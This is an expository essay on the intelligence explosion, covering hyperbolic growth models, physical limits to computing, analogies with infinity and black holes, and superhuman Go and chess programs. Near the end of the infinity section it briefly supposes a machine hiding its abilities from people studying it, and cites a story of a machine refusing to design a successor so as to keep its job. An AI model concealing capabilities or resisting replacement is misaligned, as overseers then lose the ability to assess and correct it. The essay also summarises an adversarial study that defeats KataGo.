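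Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities like this one usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and that the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He thought the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. By the time *c* reaches 100 in his equations, the infinity point is only about six weeks away and the price of computing has to halve every two weeks. He was right to stop there, because nobody could rebuild the world's chip factories that often.

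Solomonoff thought that even a hundredfold increase in the rate of progress would be more than people could absorb. The previous century had produced relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers. Any one of them might take a person years to understand, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. People could therefore lose track of progress long before anything came close to infinity.

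Later researchers treat these infinities in the same way. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that he is not sure anyone who works on such models believes a real quantity will become infinite. He compares the infinities with singularities in physics, which physicists often read as a sign that a model must break down and that something it leaves out must take over. He adds that a model can still be useful up to that point. Exponential growth, for example, often describes the beginning of an S-shaped curve that later levels off.

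A ceiling would have little effect on the timing. Suppose the quantity 1/(1 − *t*/100) follows its formula exactly until it hits a ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting value, growth stops 53 minutes before the end of year 100. If it is a billion times, growth stops about three seconds before. The formula then gives the time of the explosion almost exactly, but not how far the explosion goes.

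### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's argument in 1996 was simpler than Solomonoff's. Computing power was doubling every two years, and he supposed that the researchers responsible were themselves computers. They would still need two years of their own time for each doubling. But after the first one they would think twice as fast, so the second would take one calendar year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

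2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the total is *S*, everything after the first term adds up to *S*/2, so *S* = 2 + *S*/2 and *S* is 4. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into four years.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls this the most compelling argument for a singularity and asks whether anyone inside such an explosion would notice it. For the computers in Yudkowsky's example, each doubling takes two years as they experience time, so their total is 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which never ends. They would see ordinary exponential growth in their computing power and never reach a singularity. Only an outside observer measuring calendar time would see the doublings speed up.

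Hutter thought the people outside would soon lose track, even if they studied recordings in slow motion. Eventually they might not even recognise intelligence in what they saw, because perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. This last step is less certain than the rest, because a compressed file looks like noise only to someone who does not know how to unpack it, and the computers might choose to explain themselves slowly.

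Yudkowsky did not defend the four-year story as a forecast. In the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and then criticised it. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no reason to assume that the doublings would continue forever, or that machines would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still expected a singularity, because he thought that better minds and new technologies would speed up progress even more than faster computers would.

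In the same debate, Damien Sullivan pointed out that part of the loop already existed. Engineers were using computers to design faster computers, which they then used to design the next ones. He could not see why taking the loop further should make growth explosive rather than exponential.

### When each doubling is harder

The argument's main weakness, which Hanson pointed out in 1996, is that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take *longer* to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky answered with his four-year sum, and claimed that computers which sped themselves up could outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. Hanson replied the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed an argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

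Rising difficulty fits easily into the sum. Suppose each doubling needs *f* times as much work as the one before. The computers work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes *f*/2 times as long as the last. If *f* is below 2, the total is

2 + 2(*f*/2) + 2(*f*/2)² + … = 4/(2 − *f*) years

| *f* | Years for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite after 4 years |
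| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | Infinite after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Slower than exponential |

Yudkowsky's story corresponds to the first row, where difficulty does not rise. His claim that faster computers can outrun any increase in difficulty is false, because when *f* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. An intelligence explosion of this kind therefore depends on the value of *f*, which cannot be determined by logic alone.

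Hanson looked for evidence in the history of computing. He argued in 1998 that the number of people working on computer hardware had risen over the previous half-century without a matching fall in the doubling time, and asked whether anyone had figures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published some in 2020, finding that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Spread over about twenty doublings, that means each took about 15% more research than the last, or an *f* of 1.15.

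With this value the sum comes to about 4.7 years, so rising difficulty on this scale would barely delay Yudkowsky's singularity. But the calculation assumes that chip research consists only of thinking, so it goes twice as fast when researchers think twice as fast. Engineers also have to build factories and test chips, and faster thinking does little to speed that up. Adding researchers may not speed up the work proportionally either, because people who work on the same problems at the same time may duplicate one another's work. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

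### The time for one round

Every round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. Researchers, human or artificial, have to design a new system, build or train it, and check that it works. If every round must take at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round brings a finite improvement, so the result is finite too, however large the improvements become. A singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

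In Yudkowsky's sum, the time each doubling takes becomes absurdly short. After twenty doublings, the computers would have about one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

If instead no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings still follow Yudkowsky's schedule and take a little under four years. After that, computing power doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold each year. This growth is exponential and never becomes infinite, though people would still struggle to keep up with it.

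Ord also shows that doublings can keep getting faster forever without reaching a singularity. Suppose they take 2 years, 1 year, ⅔ of a year, ½ a year, and so on, with the *n*th taking 2/*n* years. Each is shorter than the last, but their total grows past any limit, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. More than eighty doublings would happen in the first ten years. Ord's own example is the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*·log(*A*), where *A* measures the capability of an AI system. It roughly follows this pattern, and *A* grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

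Economists usually write d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^*r* instead. In this equation, all growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, so using it rules out Ord's kind of growth from the start. Ord concludes that a singularity is harder to achieve than these models suggest, but not that an explosion is unlikely, since growth without a singularity could still be extremely fast.

### How strong is the feedback in AI research?

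Recent work tries to estimate the strength of the feedback from the economics of research. Ord describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues from 2026 that builds on an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ*·*L*^*λ*·*A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The number *λ* is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers get in one another's way. The number *β* is above zero and measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

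If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so better software has the same effect as adding researchers. With a fixed amount of computing power, the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^(1+*λ*−*β*). Growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is larger than *β*, exponential if they are equal, and slower if *λ* is smaller. If *λ* is 0.6, growth leads to a singularity when *β* is 0.4 but not when it is 0.8.

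*λ* is 1 in Yudkowsky's sum, which assumes that twice as much thinking gets the work done twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, twice as much thinking makes research about 1.4 times as fast. The doublings then stop getting faster once *f* reaches 1.4, below the limit of 2 in the table.

Nobody knows the two numbers well enough to say which case applies. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, considered how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Jones's equation this ratio is *λ*/*β*, so growth accelerates if it is above 1. They thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. On the practical question of how much faster progress would become, their informed guess was that automated research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

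Ord points out that the model describes a growing supply of human-level researchers, which he calls a "labour explosion", and leaves out any increase in intelligence. A labour explosion corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Ord thinks the model might serve as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter, but nobody has a good model of that process.

Ord lists writing code for new AI systems among the research tasks that AI already helps with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure shows that part of the loop is running, but not how strong the loop is or whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If Claude's share of the coding took no time and the rest took as long as before, coding would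 be at most about five times faster, while experiments, decisions and the building of data centres would be no faster.

### Physical limits

Even if the feedback were strong enough, the laws of physics limit what any computer can do. The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out an upper bound in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The energy of a system determines how fast it can change from one state to another, so Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre "laptop" that turns its entire mass into energy for computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits of memory, at a temperature of about a billion degrees.

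*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives tighter bounds than Lloyd's by taking gravity into account. They are a thousand times lower if the computer performs many operations at once, and a billion times lower if it performs them one at a time. A more realistic machine that stored information in atomic nuclei could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second, one after another.

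All of these limits are far away. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain is equivalent to a computer performing 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Computing power would have to double about 115 times to reach Lloyd's limit from there. In Yudkowsky's sum, the 115th doubling comes less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second before the end of the fourth year. The time needed to build anything would therefore stop the growth long before Lloyd's limit did.

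Using more matter raises the limit, but not fast enough for exponential growth to continue forever. Hutter notes that the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation of computers can expand. If it spreads in all directions at that speed, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time, becoming eight times as large each time the period since the start doubles. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth, so even a doubling of computing power every century would have to end.

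Hutter concludes that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. But today's computers are so far from physical limits that he thinks turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still be a reasonable approximation to one.

### Can intelligence itself be infinite?

Unlimited computing power would not necessarily mean unlimited intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises several of the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that nobody has settled how to measure intelligence, that further improvements might bring diminishing returns, and that intelligence might have an upper limit.

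Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that does have an upper limit. It scores an agent *π* by how well it does across all computable environments:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

An environment *μ* might be a game, a maze or a whole simulated world. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1, even with infinite computing power. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest possible score, but nobody could build it because it would need unlimited computation.

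This measure has a maximum score, so infinite intelligence is impossible by definition. Agents near the maximum can still differ greatly in capability. If one agent fails at a tenth of its tasks and another fails at one in a million, their success rates of 0.9 and 0.999999 look close, but the first agent fails 100,000 times as often.

Someone could just as well measure the average number of tasks per failure. The two agents would then score 10 and 1,000,000, and an agent that never failed would have an infinite score. Now suppose an agent's success rate starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. After *t* years it is *t*/100, so the number of tasks per failure is 1/(1 − *t*/100), which is the hyperbolic example above. The same steady improvement becomes a singularity in year 100 when measured in tasks per failure. People and operations per second can be counted, so an infinite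 number of either would mean that a formula had failed. Intelligence has no agreed unit of this kind, so an infinite value might come only from the choice of scale.

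## What does the comparison with infinity explain, and where does it mislead?

Infinity may help explain what it is like to think about a superior mind, even if no machine ever becomes infinitely intelligent. People with finite brains can reason correctly about infinite collections that they cannot picture, although learning how took more than two thousand years. Neither Good's 1965 paper nor Vinge's 1993 essay relies on this comparison. The older thinkers who worked on infinity were not writing about machines, so applying their ideas to superintelligence goes beyond what they claimed.

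### From Aristotle to Descartes

In his *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished two ways of being infinite. Something is potentially infinite if one can always go a step further, though the steps taken so far are finite in number. For example, one can halve a line, then halve one of the pieces, and so on without end. Something is actually infinite if all of it exists at once, as a completed whole. Aristotle accepted only the potential kind. He thought mathematicians would lose nothing by this, because they only need to be able to extend a finite line as far as they like.

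Even if for every possible mind there could be a smarter one, it would not follow that there could be an infinitely intelligent mind. Similarly, there is no largest whole number, yet every whole number is finite. Yudkowsky's remark that "everything goes to infinity" makes it easy to draw the mistaken conclusion about minds.

Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, argued in *On Learned Ignorance* (1440) that people learn about unknown things by comparing them with known ones. A comparison needs a proportion, and there is none between the finite and the infinite, so he concluded that nobody can come to know God this way. He compared the human intellect's approach to truth to a polygon drawn inside a circle, which gets closer to the circle as it gains sides but never becomes a circle.

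By Euclid's definition, two quantities have a ratio if some multiple of each is larger than the other. A centimetre has a ratio to the distance to the Sun, because about 15 trillion centimetres cover it, but it has no ratio to an infinite line, because no multiple of a centimetre is longer than the line. By this test, a person has a ratio to a mind that runs a million times faster.

However, two finite things can also lack a ratio if they are different kinds of quantity. For example, no multiple of a length is larger than an area. Vinge's sped-up dog suggests that strong superhumanity might differ from human intelligence in this way. Cusa's remark therefore fits a difference in kind between minds better than a difference in size, and minds can differ in kind without any of them being infinite.

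Descartes was more hopeful about what people can know. In a letter of May 1630 to Marin Mersenne, a friar and mathematician, he wrote that people can know that God is infinite and all-powerful, although their finite souls cannot comprehend him. He compared this to touching a mountain, which we can do even though we cannot put our arms round it as we could round a tree. He explained that we can know something by touching it in thought, but to comprehend it we must embrace it in thought.

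This differs from Descartes' later example of the thousand-sided figure, which he understood fully but could not picture. In the mountain example, there is something he does not grasp at all but still knows some truths about. That is probably closer to people's position with a superior mind. The mountain is also finite, so the image shows that something can be too big to embrace without being infinite.

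### Galileo's squares and Hilbert's hotel

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo asked whether there are more whole numbers than squares. Most numbers are not squares, and squares become rarer, making up a tenth of the numbers up to 100 but only a thousandth of the numbers up to a million. But every number has exactly one square, so one can pair 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9, and so on, with nothing left over on either side. This suggests that there are equally many. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities.

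Georg Cantor settled the puzzle in the 1870s by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be matched one to one. By this definition, there are as many squares as whole numbers. Cantor had to give up the rule that a whole is always larger than its part, which holds only for finite collections. For those, matching and looking for leftovers always give the same answer, so nobody had needed to choose between them.

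David Hilbert illustrated the consequences in a lecture in the 1920s. He imagined a hotel with endlessly many rooms, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a guest in every room. The manager can still take in more people:

- **One new guest.** Everyone moves from room *n* to room *n* + 1, which frees room 1.
- **A coach with endlessly many passengers.** Everyone moves from room *n* to room 2*n*, which frees all the odd-numbered rooms.
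- **Endlessly many such coaches.** The guests again move to the even-numbered rooms. The passenger in seat *s* of the first coach goes to room 3ˢ, the one in seat *s* of the second to room 5ˢ, and so on through the odd prime numbers. No two people share a room, because a number can be broken down into primes in only one way. Some rooms, such as 15, even stay empty.

But the hotel cannot hold every possible group. Suppose each traveller's name is an endless string of As and Bs, there is one traveller for every possible string, and the manager claims to have given each of them a room. We can construct a name whose first letter differs from the first letter of the name in room 1, whose second letter differs from the second letter of the name in room 2, and so on. This name belongs to one of the travellers, but it differs from the name in every room, so that traveller has no room. The same argument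 applies to any other arrangement.

The travellers therefore form a larger infinity than the rooms do. Cantor proved that every collection has more subsets than members, so there is no largest infinity.

Anyone who follows these steps can say which room a guest moves to, although nobody can picture the whole hotel. Even Cantor found his own results counterintuitive. In 1877 he sent Richard Dedekind a proof that a line contains as many points as a square, and wrote, "I see it, but I don't believe it."

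### How people reason about infinity

Psychologists have found that people who have not studied Cantor's definition tend to reason about infinite things as if they were finite. In 1979 Efraim Fischbein and two colleagues asked several hundred schoolchildren questions about infinity, including whether someone who kept dividing a line would eventually have to stop. The answers depended heavily on how the questions were framed, and they changed little after the age of about twelve. Fischbein thought infinity seems contradictory because people's ways of thinking are adapted to finite objects. He later argued that people use mental models without noticing. For example, someone who thinks of a point as a tiny dot will conclude that a longer line contains more points.

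Dina Tirosh and Pessia Tsamir showed students Galileo's problem in more than one form. When the whole numbers and the squares appeared as two separate lists, students tended to say there were more whole numbers. When the squares were written as 1², 2², 3², each beneath its root, more students said the two collections were equal in size. Many gave contradictory answers to different forms of the same question.

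People who try to imagine a superior mind probably use hidden models too, such as a clever person or a fast computer. Tirosh and Tsamir could show students that their answers about infinity conflicted. A person's assumptions about superintelligence might conflict in the same way, but the conflict is harder to expose because superintelligence has no definitions like Cantor's.

In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that people come to think of infinity as a completed thing by treating endless processes like ones that end. A process that ends, such as walking to a door, has a final result, and people imagine a final result for an endless process too. Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on never finishes, but we talk about "the set of all whole numbers" as if counting produced it.

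Lakoff and Núñez developed their theory to explain mathematics. Their evidence came mostly from analysing language and mathematical ideas rather than from experiments, and some mathematicians complained of errors in the mathematics. Still, extending the theory to machines may explain part of the appeal of the word "singularity". If machines kept improving without end, there would be no final stage, yet a single noun encourages people to imagine one.

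### Good's gods and ordinals

Good also worked on infinity, in a dispute that mattered for his ultraintelligent machine. In 1961 J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, argued that no machine could be equivalent to a human mind, because people can recognise mathematical truths that the machine cannot prove. If Lucas were right, no machine could meet Good's definition, which requires it to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities. Good first replied in *New Scientist* in 1965, the year he published that definition.

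Lucas relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Suppose a program prints theorems of arithmetic that it derives from fixed axioms by fixed rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that Gödel found a way to write an arithmetical sentence, G, which is true exactly when the program cannot prove it. If the program proved G, then G would be false, so a program that proves only truths can never prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas concluded that a person can see that G is true, but the machine can never print it, so the person is not that machine.

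Good's *Human and Machine Logic*, which appeared in 1967, answers that writing down G is itself a mechanical procedure. A second machine could do it and put Lucas out of a job. Someone can also add G to the first program's axioms, though the improved program then has a new sentence of the same kind that it cannot prove. The contest continues like this, provided that every program is consistent:

| Program | What it prints | A truth it never prints |
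|---|---|---|
| F(0) | Theorems of ordinary arithmetic | G(0) |
| F(1) | Everything from F(0), and G(0) | G(1) |
| F(2) | Everything from F(1), and G(1) | G(2) |
| … | … | … |
| F(ω) | Everything from F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on | G(ω) |
| F(ω+1) | Everything from F(ω), and G(ω) | G(ω+1) |

Good pointed out that F(ω) can be a finite program, even though it seems to need infinitely many axioms. It can print one theorem from F(0), then one each from F(0) and F(1), then one each from F(0), F(1) and F(2), and so on, so that it eventually prints every theorem of every program in the sequence.

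Ordinals are numbers for places in an order, and ω is the first transfinite *ordinal*. If a newcomer joins the front of an endless queue, everyone moves back one place and the queue looks the same as before, much like Hilbert's hotel. If she has to join behind everyone, her place comes after all the finite ones and is numbered ω. The next person is at ω+1. The place after another endless row of people is 2ω, in Good's notation, and much later places are ω², ω to the power ω, and so on.

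Good's own illustration was a chain of gods, all called ZEUS, each made by one with a higher number. ZEUS number ω comes above all the gods with finite numbers, and Good said this god was made by ZEUS number ω+1.

To continue the contest, a player has to keep naming larger ordinals, and no program can name them all. Lucas's later *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* attributes this result to the logicians Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene, and describes each new kind of ordinal as requiring a creative step. Turing had studied the subject in the 1930s, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. According to Lucas, Turing accepted that people recognise such ordinals by intuition, but did not conclude that minds are more than machines.

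Good agreed that the process deserves to be called "creative" but did not think this put it beyond machines. He believed that a well enough written program could count as far into the transfinite as any person. If Lucas can explain how he improves on a program, somebody can program that method too, and if he cannot explain it, he has not made a case. Good returned to the subject in 1969 in "Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring", where he said that Lucas's argument was really about transfinite counting and that its title should have said so.

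Lucas's *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder* accepts that a contest of this kind would end in a draw, but denies that he had proposed one. He was asking whether any particular machine is *equal* to a particular person. He argues that they are not equal, whichever is better overall, because the person can always find a truth that the machine lacks. In a further reply that Lucas quotes, Good said that Lucas must prove, not just believe, that he can always find the improvement. Such a proof would show engineers how to build a machine that could always find it too.

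Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reports that most mathematical logicians think Lucas is wrong. People might be consistent machines without being able to know it, or they might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Gödel himself thought some machine might equal human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it did. So Good probably had the stronger argument, but he answered an objection to ultraintelligent machines without showing that anyone could build one.

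The dispute also shows that a weaker mind can sometimes state a truth that a stronger one cannot. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula," which anyone except Lucas can assert without trouble. Similarly, a person who had a superintelligent program's exact rules and knew that it was consistent could in principle write down a truth that the program would never prove. In practice this might be hopeless. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected to Lucas that one must understand a program well to construct its Gödel sentence, and that a program equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand.

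### What carries over to superior minds

The best reason for comparing a superior mind with infinity is that in both cases people can describe more than they can imagine. They can work out which room a guest in Hilbert's hotel will move to without picturing the hotel, and they can predict that Deep Blue will beat a beginner without imagining its calculations. Good's ordinals extend this point slightly by showing how a finite mind can use a finite symbol for something beyond all finite numbers. Good had once assumed that a machine with finite internal storage could not reach some of these ordinals. He withdrew this assumption in 1967 because a universal computer with an unlimited tape needs only one binary digit of internal storage, though it would be "intolerably slow".

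There may also be no highest level of intelligence, just as there is no largest ordinal. But Good noted that, if a disputed axiom of set theory is true, there is a smallest ordinal that no counting program can ever reach. A series can therefore have no last step and still stay below a limit. Possible designs for minds might form such a series, in which every design could be improved but some things would remain impossible for all of them. Real machines would also face physical limits on computing, so they may well have a highest level of intelligence.

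In most other respects the comparison is misleading. Lloyd's imaginary one-kilogram computer could hold about 10³¹ bits, so the number of states it could be in has about 3 × 10³⁰ digits. That number is still finite, and no closer to infinity than the number 2. The distinction matters because people can narrow a finite gap with more time, better notes and more colleagues, though the effort required may be absurd, whereas adding finite amounts one at a time never reaches infinity.

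The gap between two minds can also vary by task, from zero at noughts and crosses to enormous at chess. The comparison with infinity leaves this out, because an infinite collection is larger than every finite one, and never by a small margin. Someone who thinks of a superintelligence as infinitely far above people may therefore fail to ask which tasks it is better at, and by how much.

A more serious difference is that infinity has no aims and does nothing. The whole numbers stayed the same while Galileo and Cantor worked on them, so mathematicians could take centuries to correct their mistakes without harming anyone. A machine with aims might react to the people studying it, either by hiding its abilities or by explaining itself to them. In his paper on ultraintelligent machines, Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want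 to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead gradually improve itself "out of all recognition".

The two cases also differ in how exact the definitions are. Cantor defined equal size precisely enough for a proof to settle a question about it, however counterintuitive the answer. His theory still needed repair, because in 1901 Bertrand Russell found that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves leads to a contradiction. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms designed to avoid the contradiction, and mathematicians still use an extended version of them.

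Nobody has comparable axioms for superior minds. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI has an exact definition, and people have proved theorems about it, but nobody could build it. The history of infinity shows that careful definitions can make something unimaginable easier to reason about, which is some reason to look for definitions of a superior mind. But good ones may not be available, or people may not find them before they need them.

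### The centre of a black hole and its horizon

Vinge compared the singularity with a black hole, not with an infinite set. His 1983 article referred to the black hole's centre, but Yudkowsky later named Vinge's school of thought after the event horizon. The centre and the event horizon would limit human knowledge in different ways.

For a black hole that does not rotate, the event horizon, which lets no signal out, has a radius of

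*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²

where *M* is the mass, *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would have a horizon about three kilometres from its centre. Physicists can use Einstein's theory of gravity to calculate what happens just inside, but someone who stays outside can never check the answer by observation.

At the centre of a black hole, general relativity breaks down because it predicts that the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Most physicists expect a better theory to combine gravity with quantum mechanics.

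The usual formula for a black hole also contains a term that becomes infinite at the horizon. This confused physicists for decades, but the infinity comes only from the coordinates used in the formula. In other coordinates, nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, and an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it. But no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre.

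Vinge's statement that "our models must be discarded" fits the centre of the black hole, where theories stop working. His "opaque wall across the future" is closer to the horizon, which limits what an observer can see. But the horizon is a poor comparison in one important way, because nothing inside a black hole can send a message out, whereas a superintelligence could talk to people, publish its designs or be watched at work. People who lived through the singularity would keep gathering evidence about what came after it.

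The centre of a black hole suggests a more modest claim, that present theories fail and people need better ones. This is more plausible, but it makes "impenetrable" the wrong word. Just as physicists may one day have a theory that works at the centre, people may one day have better models of superior minds, unless the human mind can never form them.

In the 1998 debate, Finney and colleagues also discussed an ordinary horizon, which recedes as a traveller approaches. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that people would become more intelligent as technology advanced, so they would see further ahead and always think of themselves as merely human. On this view, the singularity "is ALWAYS in the future".

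Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see the change as a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same person continues throughout. He doubted this when the change was large enough. He wrote that one could describe a child as an enhanced four-celled embryo, but the change is so great that the description seems wrong. He also imagined computer networks in which some processes were at least as capable as people, and where it might be unclear what counted as one continuing self.

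Lorrey's horizon recedes only for people whose own intelligence keeps growing. People whose intelligence stayed the same would find the new minds steadily harder to follow.

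## What has happened where machines already outperform people?

Chess players have had programs stronger than themselves for nearly thirty years, and Go players for about ten. Mathematicians have been in the same position since 2026, when AI models began proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. In all three fields, we can check how well people predicted the machines and how much they learned from them.

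### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had long considered this kind of move a mistake, because it lets the opponent take solid territory between the stone and the edge. Commentators doubted the move at first, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.

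One of AlphaGo's neural networks had learned from human games to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each move. It gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This figure describes human players, though people often repeat it as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move. AlphaGo played the move because its search through possible continuations rated it above the moves people would have chosen.

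Nobody predicted move 37, as Vinge's Principle would suggest, but many people also failed to predict the result. Lee expected to win the match 5–0 or 4–1, and most professionals also expected him to win, but he lost 4–1. Observers can confidently predict that the stronger player will win only if they know which player is stronger, and before the match AlphaGo's only published games against a professional were against one much weaker than Lee.

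Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move 78. AlphaGo's network had also estimated the chance that he would play it at about 1 in 10,000, and the program played badly afterward. So a player who is stronger overall may fail to foresee a weaker player's best move.

Experts later explained in ordinary Go terms that move 37 limited the territory Lee could build on the right side and gave AlphaGo influence in the centre. But they already knew AlphaGo had won, and it is easy to find reasons for a winning move. A better test of such explanations is whether they help people play well in new positions.

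### How human Go changed

Minkyu Shin and three colleagues looked for this kind of improvement in a 2023 PNAS paper. They collected more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have made. The less the human move lowered that chance compared with the program's move, the better they rated the decision.

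The quality of human Go players' decisions stayed fairly level for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed more often from previously played sequences, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions, so players were not just repeating a few famous AlphaGo moves.

This evidence does not separate understanding from memory. A professional can study a position with a program, memorise its recommendation and play a move absent from earlier game records. Another program will score the move highly even if the player has no idea why it works. Free programs such as Leela Zero, which appeared in 2017, show the expected replies, which players could use to work out the reasons for a move. The game records don't show how many did.

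### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and then teach people those ideas.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to the plans AlphaZero chose, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also tried to teach each concept to another AI system, and dropped any concept that did not help that system choose better moves.

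Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers report percentages, from which one can work out the number of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
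| 1 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) | 12 |
| 2 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) | 12 |
| 3 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) | 12 |
| 4 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) | 16 |

Together the four grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the second set may have been easier. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. But the grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

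In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the good square. The pawn's advance justifies what looks like a waste of time, because it weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen and still come out ahead. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why the pawn mattered. The grandmaster then found AlphaZero's plan in two of four new puzzles with the same concept, compared with none of four before.

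A grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved playing for space with fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. The grandmaster found the right move in a training puzzle but missed AlphaZero's move in the later test. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rank priorities such as king safety differently from AlphaZero, and that people may need more examples to learn this concept.

The researchers conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. That seems right for the concepts the grandmasters learned, and believers in universality would expect it. But the experiment could not have shown that some chess ideas are permanently beyond people, because the researchers removed the hardest-to-teach concepts before showing the grandmasters any.

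### The Go programs that amateurs can beat

A program can be far better than people at a game and still have weaknesses that people can exploit. In research published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and eventually won more than 97% of its games, even with KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Yet the opponent plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

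Its strategy is fairly simple. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it loses all those stones at once. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

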